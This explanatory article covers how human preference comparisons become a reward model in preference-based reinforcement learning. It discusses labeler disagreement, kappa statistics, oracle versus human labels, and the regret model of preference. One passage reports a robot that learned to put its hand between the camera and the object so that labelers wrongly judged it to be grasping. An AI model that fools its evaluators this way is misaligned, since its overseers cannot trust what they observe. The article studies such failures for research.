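# Inconsistency, ties and systematic bias in human comparisons of agent trajectories

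## How do people's comparisons of behaviour become a reward?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, from people's judgments of its behaviour. A person watches two short recordings of the agent and says which is better. A program then fits a numerical reward to many such answers, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of that reward as it can. Two groups of researchers introduced the idea independently in 2011. It is now often called reinforcement learning from human feedback, though *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) uses that term more broadly to include corrections, advice and comments in ordinary language.

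The method exists because rewards are hard to write down. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers spent two hours writing a formula to reward a simulated robot for doing a backflip. The formula worked, but the resulting backflip was less elegant than one trained from about 900 human answers, which took one person less than an hour to give. However, the method depends on the person, and people don't always judge the same behaviour the same way. A hand-written formula may be badly chosen, but it always gives the same behaviour the same score.

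### Agents, clips and returns

At each step, an agent observes its situation (for a robot, perhaps the angles and speeds of its joints) and takes an action, such as driving a motor harder. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment gives a reward, which is a number, after each action, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

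A trajectory is an agent's sequence of situations and actions. A clip, which most papers call a segment, is a short stretch of a trajectory. The return of a clip is the sum of its rewards, so a clip of four steps with rewards of 1, 0, 1.5 and 0.5 has a return of 3.

Benchmark tasks come with a reward that their designers wrote, here called the task score. In preference-based training, the agent learns from a reward model instead. This is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a situation and an action and outputs a reward. Researchers use the task score only afterwards, to measure how well the agent did.

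### The training loop

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, break the process into four steps.

1. The policy acts for a while, at first more or less at random, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program picks pairs of clips from the store and shows them to a labeler, the person who compares them.
3. The program refits the reward model so that it predicts the answers collected so far.
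4. The policy trains on the rewards that the model puts out. The loop then goes back to the second step, with clips of the newer behaviour.

In their own experiments Metcalf and colleagues went round this loop ten times, with 100 labeled pairs in each round.

The labeler sees very little of what the agent does. The backflipping robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience but needed less than an hour of human attention. The model generalizes from the clips the labeler watched to assign rewards to everything else. This makes the method practical, but it also means a mistaken answer can affect far more than the clip it was about.

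The pairs are also selected rather than sampled at random from the agent's behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained three reward models, each on a different random draw from the same labels. They then generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most. This was meant to use people's time on the most informative pairs, but in some tasks it gave worse results than choosing pairs at random.

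### From a choice to a number

A labeler supplies a choice and the policy needs a number for every step. The usual bridge between them is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the return that the reward model currently gives to clip A, and R(B) for that of clip B. The predicted probability that a person prefers A is

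P(A ≻ B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(R(B) − R(A))]

The chance that a person chooses one clip over another depends only on the difference between their returns, and it follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. If the returns are equal, the chance is 50%, and it approaches 100% as the first clip's lead grows. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

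Suppose the model gives clip A a return of 3 and clip B a return of 2. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(2) is about 7.4. Dividing 20.1 by their sum, 27.5, gives 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A 73% of the time.

Fitting the reward model means changing its parameters until predictions like this one match the labels. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = − Σ [μ(A) log P(A ≻ B) + μ(B) log P(B ≻ A)]

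The sum runs over all labeled pairs. If the labeler chose A, then μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0, so the pair's loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, for a label of A and −log 0.27, or 1.31, for a label of B. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the label, not on whether the label is correct. Even if A really is the better clip, the fitting procedure moves the returns further to accommodate a label of B than a label of A.

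| Lead of clip A in return | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the label says A | Loss if the label says B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 5.01 |

The formula turns the frequency of a choice into the size of a reward difference. If 73 out of 100 labels on a pair favor A, the loss is lowest when A's reward is about 1 higher than B's. If 90 favor A, the best difference is about 2.2. If all 100 favor A, a larger difference always lowers the loss, so the difference would keep growing unless something else in the training limited it. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a somewhat unreliable labeler can therefore be more informative than a perfect one, because perfect answers reveal only which clip is better, while the pattern of mistakes also reveals by how much. This holds only if people make fewer mistakes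 as the difference grows.

The labels do not fully determine the reward. Returns of 103 and 102 give the same predicted probability, 73%, as returns of 3 and 2, so the zero point of the reward is arbitrary. The labels also leave open how a clip's return is divided among its steps. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that comparisons constrain the order of clips without singling out one reward for each step. If a robot stumbles and recovers, it may earn its return of 3 evenly or all at once at the end, and a label on the whole clip is consistent with both. Choosing between them requires comparisons of other clips in which the same situations appear in different combinations.

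The formula also assumes that labelers don't care when things happen within a clip, since it adds up the steps with equal weight, and that all labelers share the same underlying reward. Most work still starts from these assumptions. *SP3O* (2026) describes the undiscounted return of the clip as the usual basis for modelling preferences, and *PrefO2O* (2026) uses the same Bradley–Terry formula and cross-entropy loss that Christiano and colleagues used nine years earlier.

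### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind were the first to make this procedure work with large neural networks, and later studies borrow much of their set-up. They trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari video games. For most of these, the labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm and received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They compared clips lasting 1 to 2 seconds and took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them. Each robotics task used 700 answers and each Atari game 5,500, so an experiment took between half an hour and five hours of human time.

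The researchers chose the clip length by trial. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while just to understand what they were seeing. The researchers settled on roughly the shortest length at which the time people took to answer was determined by viewing time rather than by this initial delay.

The written instructions told labelers to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see happening in it. For the Atari games, labelers were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, whether it had more lives left and whether it had reached a higher level. If the agent had died before the clip began, they were to treat the clip as average play, but if the clip might contain even one frame of the death, they were to treat it as definitely bad. These rules bring the human judgment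 closer to what the formula assumes, since a clip's return contains only the rewards earned inside it. They are also unnatural to follow, because a person who sees a car heading for a wall in the last frame has to ignore the crash.

Some instructions also told people how to judge. For Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, people were to look first at movement to the right and use height to decide near-ties. The labels from such a task therefore reflect how well people applied a rule as much as what they themselves liked.

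Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons between two clips than consistent scores. Scoring requires a steady standard, but a labeler's standard tends to shift as the agent improves and earlier good runs start to look poor. In a comparison, the labeler only has to judge one clip against the other. When the team replaced the human labelers with a program that reported exact returns, reward models trained on comparisons still did much better on the robotics tasks than models trained on the returns themselves, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither format was consistently better. However, a comparison gives very little information, at most one yes or no about two whole clips.

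### Oracle labelers

Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments without people. A program looked up the task scores of both clips and always chose the clip with the higher score. Such a program is called an oracle labeler, a synthetic labeler or a scripted teacher. (Kaufmann and colleagues use "oracle" for whoever answers the questions, including people.) Metcalf and colleagues describe it as the most commonly used labeler in this field, and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) reports that most robotics work on human preferences still relies on one because of cost.

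Using an oracle labeler saves time as well as money. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for preference-based training, explain that testing many algorithms with real people would be too slow. An oracle labeler answers at once. Its preferences also come from a known reward, so researchers can check exactly how much of that reward the trained agent collects. They can't do this with real people, because the true reward is unknown.

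Studies that include people at all often do so in a small supplementary test, as in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Its method scored 78.6 on average with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human labels, but the difference varied by task. With human labels, the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8 on one walking task and rose slightly on a hopping task. Results on robotics tasks in 2017 varied just as widely. Human answers ranged from half as useful as scripted ones to equally useful, and were clearly better on one task where the instructions put standing upright first.

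An oracle labeler is error-free only as measured by the task score. People also judge by other criteria. For some pairs in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower return. An experiment that uses only an oracle leaves out both these differences in judgment and people's mistakes.

### Random error and systematic bias

Labeling mistakes can be random or systematic, and the two kinds affect the reward model very differently. Random error favours no particular behaviour. For example, a labeler might mean to press the left arrow key and hit the right one. Lee and colleagues imitate such slips with a simulated labeler that reverses 10% of its answers by chance. If this labeler compares successful grasps by a robot hand with failed ones 1,000 times, about 900 answers will favour the successful grasp. The reward model will estimate the difference in reward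 at about 2.2, which is lower than it would be with flawless answers. But it will still rank successful grasps above failed ones, and more labels will make that ranking more certain.

The Bradley–Terry curve by itself implies that people almost never err when one clip is far better, but people can pick the wrong clip by accident on an easy pair as readily as on a hard one. Christiano and colleagues therefore adjusted their formula to assume that one answer in ten is a coin toss. Under that assumption, the predicted preference can never exceed 95%, which limits the loss a single wrong label can produce.

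Systematic bias skews comparisons in the same direction whenever the same kind of behaviour appears. OpenAI's researchers encountered it when they trained a robot to grasp objects. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so it looked to the labelers as if it was holding the object when it had not touched it. Any careful person looking through that camera would have made the same mistake, so more labels would have reinforced the error in the reward model. The formula has no term for this kind of error and treats it as a preference. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for the labelers to judge.

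## How much do people disagree about which behaviour is better?

A single label can't show whether an error is random or systematic, so researchers have to compare labels with one another or with an outside standard. Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same answer about the same pair of clips. Self-consistency is how often one person gives the same answer when shown the same pair again. Match with the task score is how often a person picks the clip that an oracle labeler would pick.

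A set of labels can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. The people who misjudged OpenAI's grasping robot probably agreed with one another, and would probably have given the same answers a day later, but a program with access to the hand's position would have shown that they were all wrong. A labeler with unusual taste may be perfectly self-consistent and still disagree with everyone else. High agreement is evidence against random error, but it can't rule out a mistake that everyone shares.

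### Percent agreement and kappa

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of pairs on which two labelers gave the same answer. However, it includes agreement by chance. Two people who answer by tossing coins agree half the time, and two who each choose the left-hand clip 90% of the time without looking agree 82% of the time.

Kappa corrects for luck:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often people use each answer. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Cohen's kappa is for two labelers, and Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups. In Fleiss' kappa, P_o is the share of all possible labeler pairs who gave the same answer, averaged over all the pairs of clips, and P_e is the sum of the squared shares of each answer.

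Suppose five people each judge four pairs of clips. Five people make ten pairings.

| Pair of clips | Chose left | Chose right | Pairings that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 6 of 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 of 10 |

Of the 40 pairings, 26 agree, so P_o is 0.65. People chose left 12 times out of 20 and right 8 times, so P_e is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Kappa is (0.65 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.27. A common convention, with arbitrary cut-offs, counts values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement and from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

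One weakness of kappa is that it drops when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), people judged whether AI agents had completed tasks on a computer. Two judges agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs and 97.7% of another's, but kappa was lower for the first agent (0.86) than for the second (0.88). Those figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 90% agreement for the first agent and 81% for the second. *iOSWorld* (2026), a set of test tasks for phone agents, has the same problem, because the agents met 67% of the grading criteria. The problem is smaller when people compare clips, because researchers can shuffle which clip appears on the left.

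### Fifty labelers per pair

Metcalf and colleagues at Apple measured disagreement on clips in unusual depth. They trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. In each of the ten rounds of feedback, they took 200 pairs of clips for each task and showed every pair to 50 people. Each person read a description of the task and picked the clip that showed it better, or answered that the clips were equally good or that they couldn't tell. In all, 2,033 people gave about 280,000 answers.

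The majority answer became the label, so a narrow vote had the same effect as a unanimous one. The team discarded pairs where the majority couldn't tell which clip was better, at most 27 of the 200 in any round, and trained the reward model on 100 of the rest. The first round used the same clips for all three tasks and changed only the question, because the figure had not yet learned anything about the tasks.

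Across the three tasks, agreement was close to chance in the first round, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1, and rose to about 0.45 in the last. If people had used only two answers, equally often, and every pair had been equally hard, 50 people would typically have split 33 to 17 at a kappa of 0.1 and 42 to 8 at 0.45.

Some of the real pairs were harder to judge than others. In the first round, about 30 of them reached a kappa of around 0.5, but most pairs scored below 0.4 on a scale from 0 for an even split to 1 for a unanimous vote. In a two-way vote, a score below 0.4 means a split closer than about 80 to 20. By the eighth round, people largely agreed about standing, but for walking and running, pairs with low agreement were still about as common as pairs with high agreement.

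The crowd's first-round labels matched the oracle's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. When people picked a winner for running, they agreed with the oracle somewhat more than 58% of the time. The crowd sometimes declared a tie and the oracle never did, so those ties count as mismatches.

The team then compared the agents trained on each set of labels. They divided each agent's task score by the score of an agent trained directly on the task score, and averaged this ratio over training. A result of 1 means that the agent trained on labels did as well, on average, as the one trained directly on the task score.

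| Task | Labels | After first round only | Steps 0–190,000 | Steps 190,000–500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | Human | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Stand | Oracle | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Walk | Human | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Walk | Oracle | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.91 |
| Run | Human | 1.01 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Run | Oracle | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The first column of results comes from a separate test in which people and the oracle labeled identical clips and the agent then trained for 20,000 steps. Agents trained on human labels did better on all three tasks. The 1.01 for running is relative to an agent that had probably also learned very little by then, so it doesn't show that the figure could run. Over the whole labeling period, the two sources of labels gave almost equal results. After the last round of labels, at step 190,000, the agents trained on oracle labels did slightly better on running and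 much better on standing.

### Why did agreement rise while human labels fell behind?

People agreed least when their labels were more useful than the oracle's and most when their labels were less useful, which is the opposite of what we would expect if agreement measured label quality.

The crowd's early advantage is easier to explain. Each label was a majority vote of 50 people, which removes most random error. If each person independently has a 66% chance of picking the better clip, as in the 33-to-17 split above, the majority will pick it more than 98% of the time. So labels can be very reliable even when kappa is 0.1. With only one labeler per pair, the same disagreement would be a serious problem, because about a third of the labels would go against the majority. Metcalf and colleagues suggest another reason. Their crowd could call two bad clips equal, while the oracle always picked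 a winner, however little the difference meant.

The researchers explain the late rounds by saying that people struggle to tell clips apart once the figure is close to the target behaviour. The results for walking give this some support, because the crowd matched the oracle less often in the last two rounds, about when the agents' scores began to diverge. But people who can't tell two clips apart should disagree more or call more ties. Agreement rose instead, and the same paper concludes from this that choosing had become easier.

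Standing fits the explanation worst. The crowd moved steadily toward clear preferences and called fewer ties as training went on, yet standing had the lowest match with the oracle during training and the largest gap at the end. People seem to have agreed with one another on something other than what the task score measured. Their agreement could come from a shared misperception or from a different but reasonable idea of what good standing looks like.

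People may also change what they look for as an agent improves. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), labelers who compared videos of a robot folding shorts could name their own criteria. At first they mostly judged the overall quality of the fold, and later they paid more attention to wrinkles and to how well the edges lined up. If Metcalf's labelers also changed their criteria, a single reward model had to fit early and late answers that were based on different criteria. Metcalf's study has no direct evidence on whether they did, because its labelers answered one overall question. The agent that learned to walk from their labels lifted both feet off the ground at once, which is technically running, and this suggests that the labelers interpreted the task loosely.

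The gap is also hard to attribute to the late labels alone. It opened during the 310,000 steps after people stopped labeling, when each agent trained on a fixed reward model and could reach behaviour that nobody had judged. The two reward models had also learned from different clips, since each agent produced its own after the first round. Isolating the quality of late labels would require giving people and the oracle the same late clips and training a fresh agent on each set of answers. Metcalf and colleagues made that comparison only for the first round, where people did better.

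They tested whether agreement is a good way to choose training data. They trained agents on one of three sets of pairs from the first round: the 100 with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, or 100 chosen at random. High-agreement pairs scored lower than random pairs for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87). They scored higher only for running (1.08 against 1.01), and that difference was within the normal variation between runs. Low-agreement pairs did worst on every task, scoring 0.44 for standing, 0.49 for walking and 0.87 for running.

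So very low agreement is a warning sign, but selecting for high agreement didn't reliably help. One likely reason is that people agree most on easy pairs. A reward model trained only on easy pairs learns that falling over is bad but learns little about pairs that are closer in quality. But only 173 pairs were usable in this test, so the high-agreement and low-agreement groups shared 27 of them. The test also did not cover the later rounds, when agreement and usefulness moved in opposite directions.

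### Crowds, experts and other kinds of clip

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) compared crowd workers with experts in *Uni-RLHF*, a platform for collecting human feedback, using clips of a simulated car turning left at a junction. The researchers acted as the experts, labeling 300 clips and treating their own answers as correct. One group of crowd workers saw only a description of the task, and a second also saw five worked examples from the experts. For a third, the researchers also added filters that discarded labels from workers who did badly on expert-labeled checks. Accuracy improved with each addition and reached 98%.

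That number is weak evidence of how well an untrained crowd judges driving. The examples taught workers the experts' standard, and the filters removed people who didn't follow it, so the procedure itself produced some of the agreement. The result does show that a crowd can learn to reproduce an expert's judgments of driving, but not that those judgments are right.

Yuan and colleagues also trained agents on labels from their crowd of about 100 people, none of whom had a background in robotics or reinforcement learning. Across three driving tasks, the agents succeeded 71% of the time with crowd labels, 63% with an oracle's labels and 70% with a carefully hand-designed reward. On simulated running, hopping and walking, which labels worked better depended on the reward network. With one learning algorithm and a simple reward network, agents scored 51.9 on average with crowd labels and 74.8 with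 oracle labels. With the same algorithm and labels but a transformer, the type of network behind language models, as the reward network, they scored 71.8 with crowd labels and 63.3 with oracle labels. An agent's performance alone is therefore a poor measure of label quality, and the same caution applies to the late gap in Metcalf's study.

Experts also disagree with the oracle. For *Preference Transformer* (2023), the researchers labeled the clips themselves and still often disagreed with the oracle on every type of task. In a maze, for example, they considered which way the robot was heading, which the oracle did not account for. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one existing method did much worse with an oracle's labels than with human ones, and warns against treating the two as interchangeable.

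Agreement is higher for videos of robot arms handling objects. *R2S-Eval* (2026) had three people each compare 200 pairs of videos from a standard set of simulated tasks and 200 from simulations built to imitate a real robot. All three agreed on 78.5% of the first group and 80.0% of the second. Since they had to choose one video or the other, this means two people agreed about 86% of the time on average, a kappa of roughly 0.7. In two thirds of the pairs, both robots succeeded or both failed, so people could not choose by success alone. The higher agreement may be partly because they had a list of criteria, including smoothness and control of force, and because Metcalf's labelers were often comparing the movements of a figure that had barely begun to learn.

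People agree even more when they only have to say whether a robot succeeded. For *PROVE* (2026), an automated method of judging household robots, a second person rechecked 1,000 runs and gave the same verdict as the first on 95.4% of them. People also reviewed 8,677 runs on which PROVE and the simulator's built-in success test disagreed. Without seeing either verdict, they agreed with PROVE on about 95% of these runs. Disputed runs are not typical, but these show that a built-in test can be wrong in thousands of cases, and that a person's disagreement with it is weak evidence that the person is wrong.

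Researchers built some sets of comparisons in ways that make it impossible to measure how much people disagree. *DriveJudge* (2026) uses 862 pairs of driving trajectories that the language model GPT-4 labeled and people then checked, and the researchers removed the ambiguous cases. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs* (2026), 21 people compared pairs of driving videos in seven scenarios, mainly to test whether a program's rankings looked reasonable to them. Letting people decline to answer has a similar effect. *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) asked five people which of two simulated robot hands moved more like a human's, and told them to choose only if they saw a clear difference. They answered "Not Sure" in 51% to 62% of the evaluation trials, so any agreement rate based on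 the rest would leave out the trials they found hardest.

### Runs of language-model agents

People now also compare the work of language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools such as a search engine or a booking system. Each run is a trajectory, like a robot's, but the labeler usually reads a transcript instead of watching a video.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, built a benchmark of paired transcripts and had two people independently judge 291 of the pairs. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.86 for refusing unsafe requests, 0.81 for situations in which the tools were irrelevant or unavailable, 0.75 for recovering from errors and 0.71 for complex planning. Agreement may be lower for planning because judging a plan means following constraints across many steps, whereas an unsafe answer is often visible in a single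 passage.

All four values are higher than anything Metcalf found across the three walking-figure tasks, but the pairs had been heavily filtered before people saw them. Three language models scored every transcript, and the researchers discarded cases that stayed ambiguous after a further review. They then kept a pair only if a separate model, comparing the two transcripts directly, preferred the same one. The audit therefore shows that the benchmark's labels are dependable, but it doesn't estimate how often people would disagree about two runs picked at random.

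Agreement also depends on what differs between the runs. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that book taxis. Labelers read pairs of transcripts in which the agent had completed the same booking, and said which was more efficient. Two labelers agreed on all 17 pairs in which one agent had sent the user more messages, but on 78.3% of the 23 pairs that differed only in the number of tool calls (kappa 0.66). An extra message clearly takes up the user's time, but an extra tool call might be wasted effort or a sensible check that the pickup point was right. The samples are small, and the 95% interval around 78.3% runs from about 58% to 90%.

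Other comparisons of agents' work give a wide range of results:

- For *EvolvingWorld* (2026), three people compared runs in which agents played characters from fiction, and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.8 on overall quality.
- In *GAMEGO* (2026), six reviewers played pairs of video games that agents had programmed. Any two reviewers agreed on 82% to 85% of the pairs, depending on the experiment.
- In *ReFigBench* (2026), people compared scientific figures that AI systems had redrawn as slides. On the 154 pairs that more than one person judged, they agreed only 59.1% of the time, partly because many answers were ties.

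The people judging the games and figures saw only the finished products, not how the agent had worked. Their choices can still be used to check an assumption behind the Bradley–Terry model, that choices become more predictable as the difference in quality grows. In *ReFigBench*, an automated judge scored each figure. When two scores were within two points, people with a clear preference agreed with the judge 46.7% of the time, no better than chance. When the scores were more than ten points apart, they agreed 87.0% of the time. The pattern was the same in the taxi study, where a formula that Han and colleagues had fitted to earlier answers predicted 58.3% of choices when the agents differed by one to three unnecessary messages, and all of them when the difference was larger.

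The agreement rate therefore depends as much on which pairs are compared as on who judges them. A researcher who audits clear-cut pairs will find high agreement. A training program that selects pairs on which its reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues' did, may well select harder ones, so its labels could be less consistent than such an audit suggests.

Agreement depends just as much on the question people are asked. They can often agree on whether an agent did what it was supposed to without agreeing on how it went about it. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two people judged whether an agent had acted safely and gave the same verdict on 97.2% of 216 runs. In *Hippo* (2026), two people agreed on 97.5% of 200 web-browsing runs, with a kappa of 0.95, although the sample contained only runs that an automated evaluator had already accepted. For *AgentHabit* (2026), by contrast, three people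 described how agents behaved in 17 runs, using 23 categories of behaviour. They were unanimous on only 47.3% of the descriptions, though at least two of them agreed on 93.1%.

Researchers who train language models had the same problem before agents were common. Kaufmann and colleagues describe an early project in which people picked the best of four texts, so chance agreement was 25%. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but with their paid labelers 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task. Corrected for chance, agreement was about 0.47 among the researchers and 0.17 or 0.28 with the labelers. The labelers had evidently learned to judge something other than what the researchers wanted. A later team worked closely with its labelers and reached 77% agreement, though on a different task.

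### Asking the same person twice

All of these figures compare one person with another, or with a program. There seems to be no published measurement of how consistently one person judges the same pair of clips of behaviour. Metcalf's study could not provide one, because its platform never let the same person judge the same pair twice. The closest study is *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), whose participants see a scene and choose which of several actions a robot should take. It repeats some scenes to check whether each participant makes the same choices. It treats differences between participants as real differences in preference, and only a participant's own inconsistency as noise. But choosing an action for a scene is a different task from comparing two clips, and people may be more or less consistent at it.

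Without this measurement, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement between labelers is carelessness and how much is a real difference of opinion. For example, Metcalf's first-round kappa was 0.1, which in the simplified two-answer case means that any two people agreed 55% of the time. That kappa could arise if all the labelers had the same idea of good walking but were very unsure how to apply it, in which case each would have repeated their own answer only 55% of the time. It could also arise if each labeler had a firm but different idea of good walking, in which case everyone would have repeated their answer every time.

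Collecting more answers per pair will average out the noise if people are unsure, but if they hold different standards, it will only establish which standard is most popular. In that case, the researchers would do better to explain the task more precisely or to decide whose standard they want. Metcalf's participants gave 138 answers each on average, so showing everyone ten of their pairs a second time to find out which is true would have added only about 7% to the work.

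## When someone prefers the lower-scoring clip, is the label wrong?

A perfectly consistent labeler could still disagree with an oracle labeler on many pairs. Researchers usually count these disagreements as mistakes, because the task score is the only fixed standard they have. But a person may have good reason to consider other things besides the rewards in each clip, such as which way a robot in a maze is heading. Most people would prefer a clip in which the robot turns toward its goal to one in which it turns away, even though the first may earn no more reward.

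Someone who prefers the lower-scoring clip may want something the task score leaves out, such as an elegant backflip. They may share the task designers' goal but judge each clip partly by what they expect to happen next. Or they may have misread the video or pressed the wrong key.

### Where a clip starts and ends

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Their definition uses the value of a situation, V*, which is the most reward an agent could still collect from there if it acted perfectly. In a deterministic task, where an action in a given situation always has the same result,

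regret = V*(start) − (return + V*(end))

V*(start) is what a perfect agent would have collected from the beginning of the clip onward. The part in brackets is what this agent collected during the clip plus the most it can still collect afterwards. Regret is zero if every action was the best available, and positive otherwise. The predicted preference follows the same logistic curve as before, with regret in place of return:

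P(A ≻ B) = 1 / [1 + exp(regret(A) − regret(B))]

Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 point for each coin it picks up, but the move into its destination earns 50 points instead of losing 1. It starts four moves from the destination, so its best possible total is 47, from three ordinary moves and then the delivery. In clip A it drives three moves toward the destination. In clip B it drives three moves away from it and picks up a coin on each.

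| Clip | Return | V*(end) | Return + V*(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ends beside the destination | −3 | 50 | 47 | 0 |
| B: ends seven moves away with three coins | 0 | 44 | 44 | 3 |

An oracle labeler picks B. The usual model, which Knox and colleagues call the partial-return model, predicts that people will pick B 95% of the time, while the regret model predicts 95% for A. A person who picks A has judged the driving correctly, because a van that starts as in A can finish with a score 3 higher than one that starts as in B. The label counts as a mistake only because the clip stops one move before the delivery.

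Christiano and colleagues' instructions ask people not to judge a clip by what is likely to happen after it ends, even if it shows a car heading for a wall. Knox and colleagues compare such a car with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. The partial-return model ranks the first car higher because only the second has incurred a penalty so far, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

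When chance affects the outcome, regret compares each action with the best action on average, so good or bad luck doesn't count. One of their proofs uses a choice between a safe action that pays 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, someone who always prefers the higher return will rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last, so their labels can't show whether the agent should gamble. Someone who judges by regret will prefer even a losing gamble to the safe action when the prize is 11. An oracle labeler would call that preference a mistake, but it is the label that teaches the agent to take a good bet.

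Whether people judge decisions or outcomes probably depends on how researchers ask. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that training labelers or rewording the question can change which rule their answers follow, even when all the labelers have learned the same rewards.

### Testing the regret model on people

Knox and colleagues tested their account with a more elaborate version of the delivery game, played on a ten-by-ten grid. They taught online workers the rewards as sums of money: $50 for reaching the destination, a loss of $50 for hitting a sheep, and small gains or losses for coins, roadblocks and road surfaces. The workers drove the van themselves and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Since everyone had learned the same rewards, a worker who chose the lower-scoring clip was less likely to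 have had a different goal in mind.

The team recruited 143 people, then removed 58 who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep. That left 50 people and 1,812 comparisons. Hitting a sheep is bad under both models, so the second filter doesn't obviously favour either one. But it removed about 40% of the people who had passed the test, so the results describe only labelers who reliably accepted the game's goal.

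To separate the effect of a clip's start and end from the effect of its return, the researchers looked at two groups of pairs. In one group, the first clip always earned 1 less than the second, and in the other it always earned 2 less. If people judged only by return, nothing else about the clips should have predicted their choices within a group. But in both groups, the more the van's position improved during a clip, the more likely people were to choose it, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. This is the study's clearest evidence that people consider more than a clip's return.

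The regret model also predicted the full set of answers better, though neither model predicted them well. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which correspond to giving the actual answer a typical probability of about 56%, 54% and 50%. Part of the remaining error was unavoidable, because the data included answers of "same", which neither model can predict better than guessing does. The researchers had also chosen many pairs because the two models disagree on them, so the gap between the models may be smaller for ordinary clips. Allowing for a fixed share of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve either model's fit.

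When the researchers fitted the weights in the regret formula to the data, a clip's end counted almost as much as its return (0.94 against 1), and its start counted about half as much (0.53). The regret formula gives all three equal weight. So people seem to have only partly accounted for how good the van's starting position was. Some of the weight on the end could also be recency weighting, since people see the end of a clip last.

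The team then fitted rewards to the human answers and worked out the best behaviour under each fitted reward. With about 180 comparisons or more, both models always produced near-perfect driving, although the regret model's was usually slightly better. With 18 to 90 comparisons, the regret model did so more often. In this small game, assuming the wrong model mostly meant needing more labels.

The gap between the models was far larger when the researchers left out pairs containing a clip that ended early. The partial-return model then scored −12.7 and the regret model 0.999. However, this gap is only weak evidence about how people judge clips. When all clips have the same length, the partial-return model leaves the zero point of the reward arbitrary. The zero point matters a great deal in a game that ends at the destination, because if every ordinary move earns a small positive reward instead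 of a small negative one, the best plan is never to arrive. The regret model avoids this problem because a change in the best plan also changes each clip's regret.

The regret model is harder to use because V* depends on the reward that the program is still learning, and the best possible behaviour changes whenever that reward does. Knox and colleagues approximated V* by reusing the best policies for 70 other reward functions, in a game whose reward had only six components. They left the extension to large neural networks for later work.

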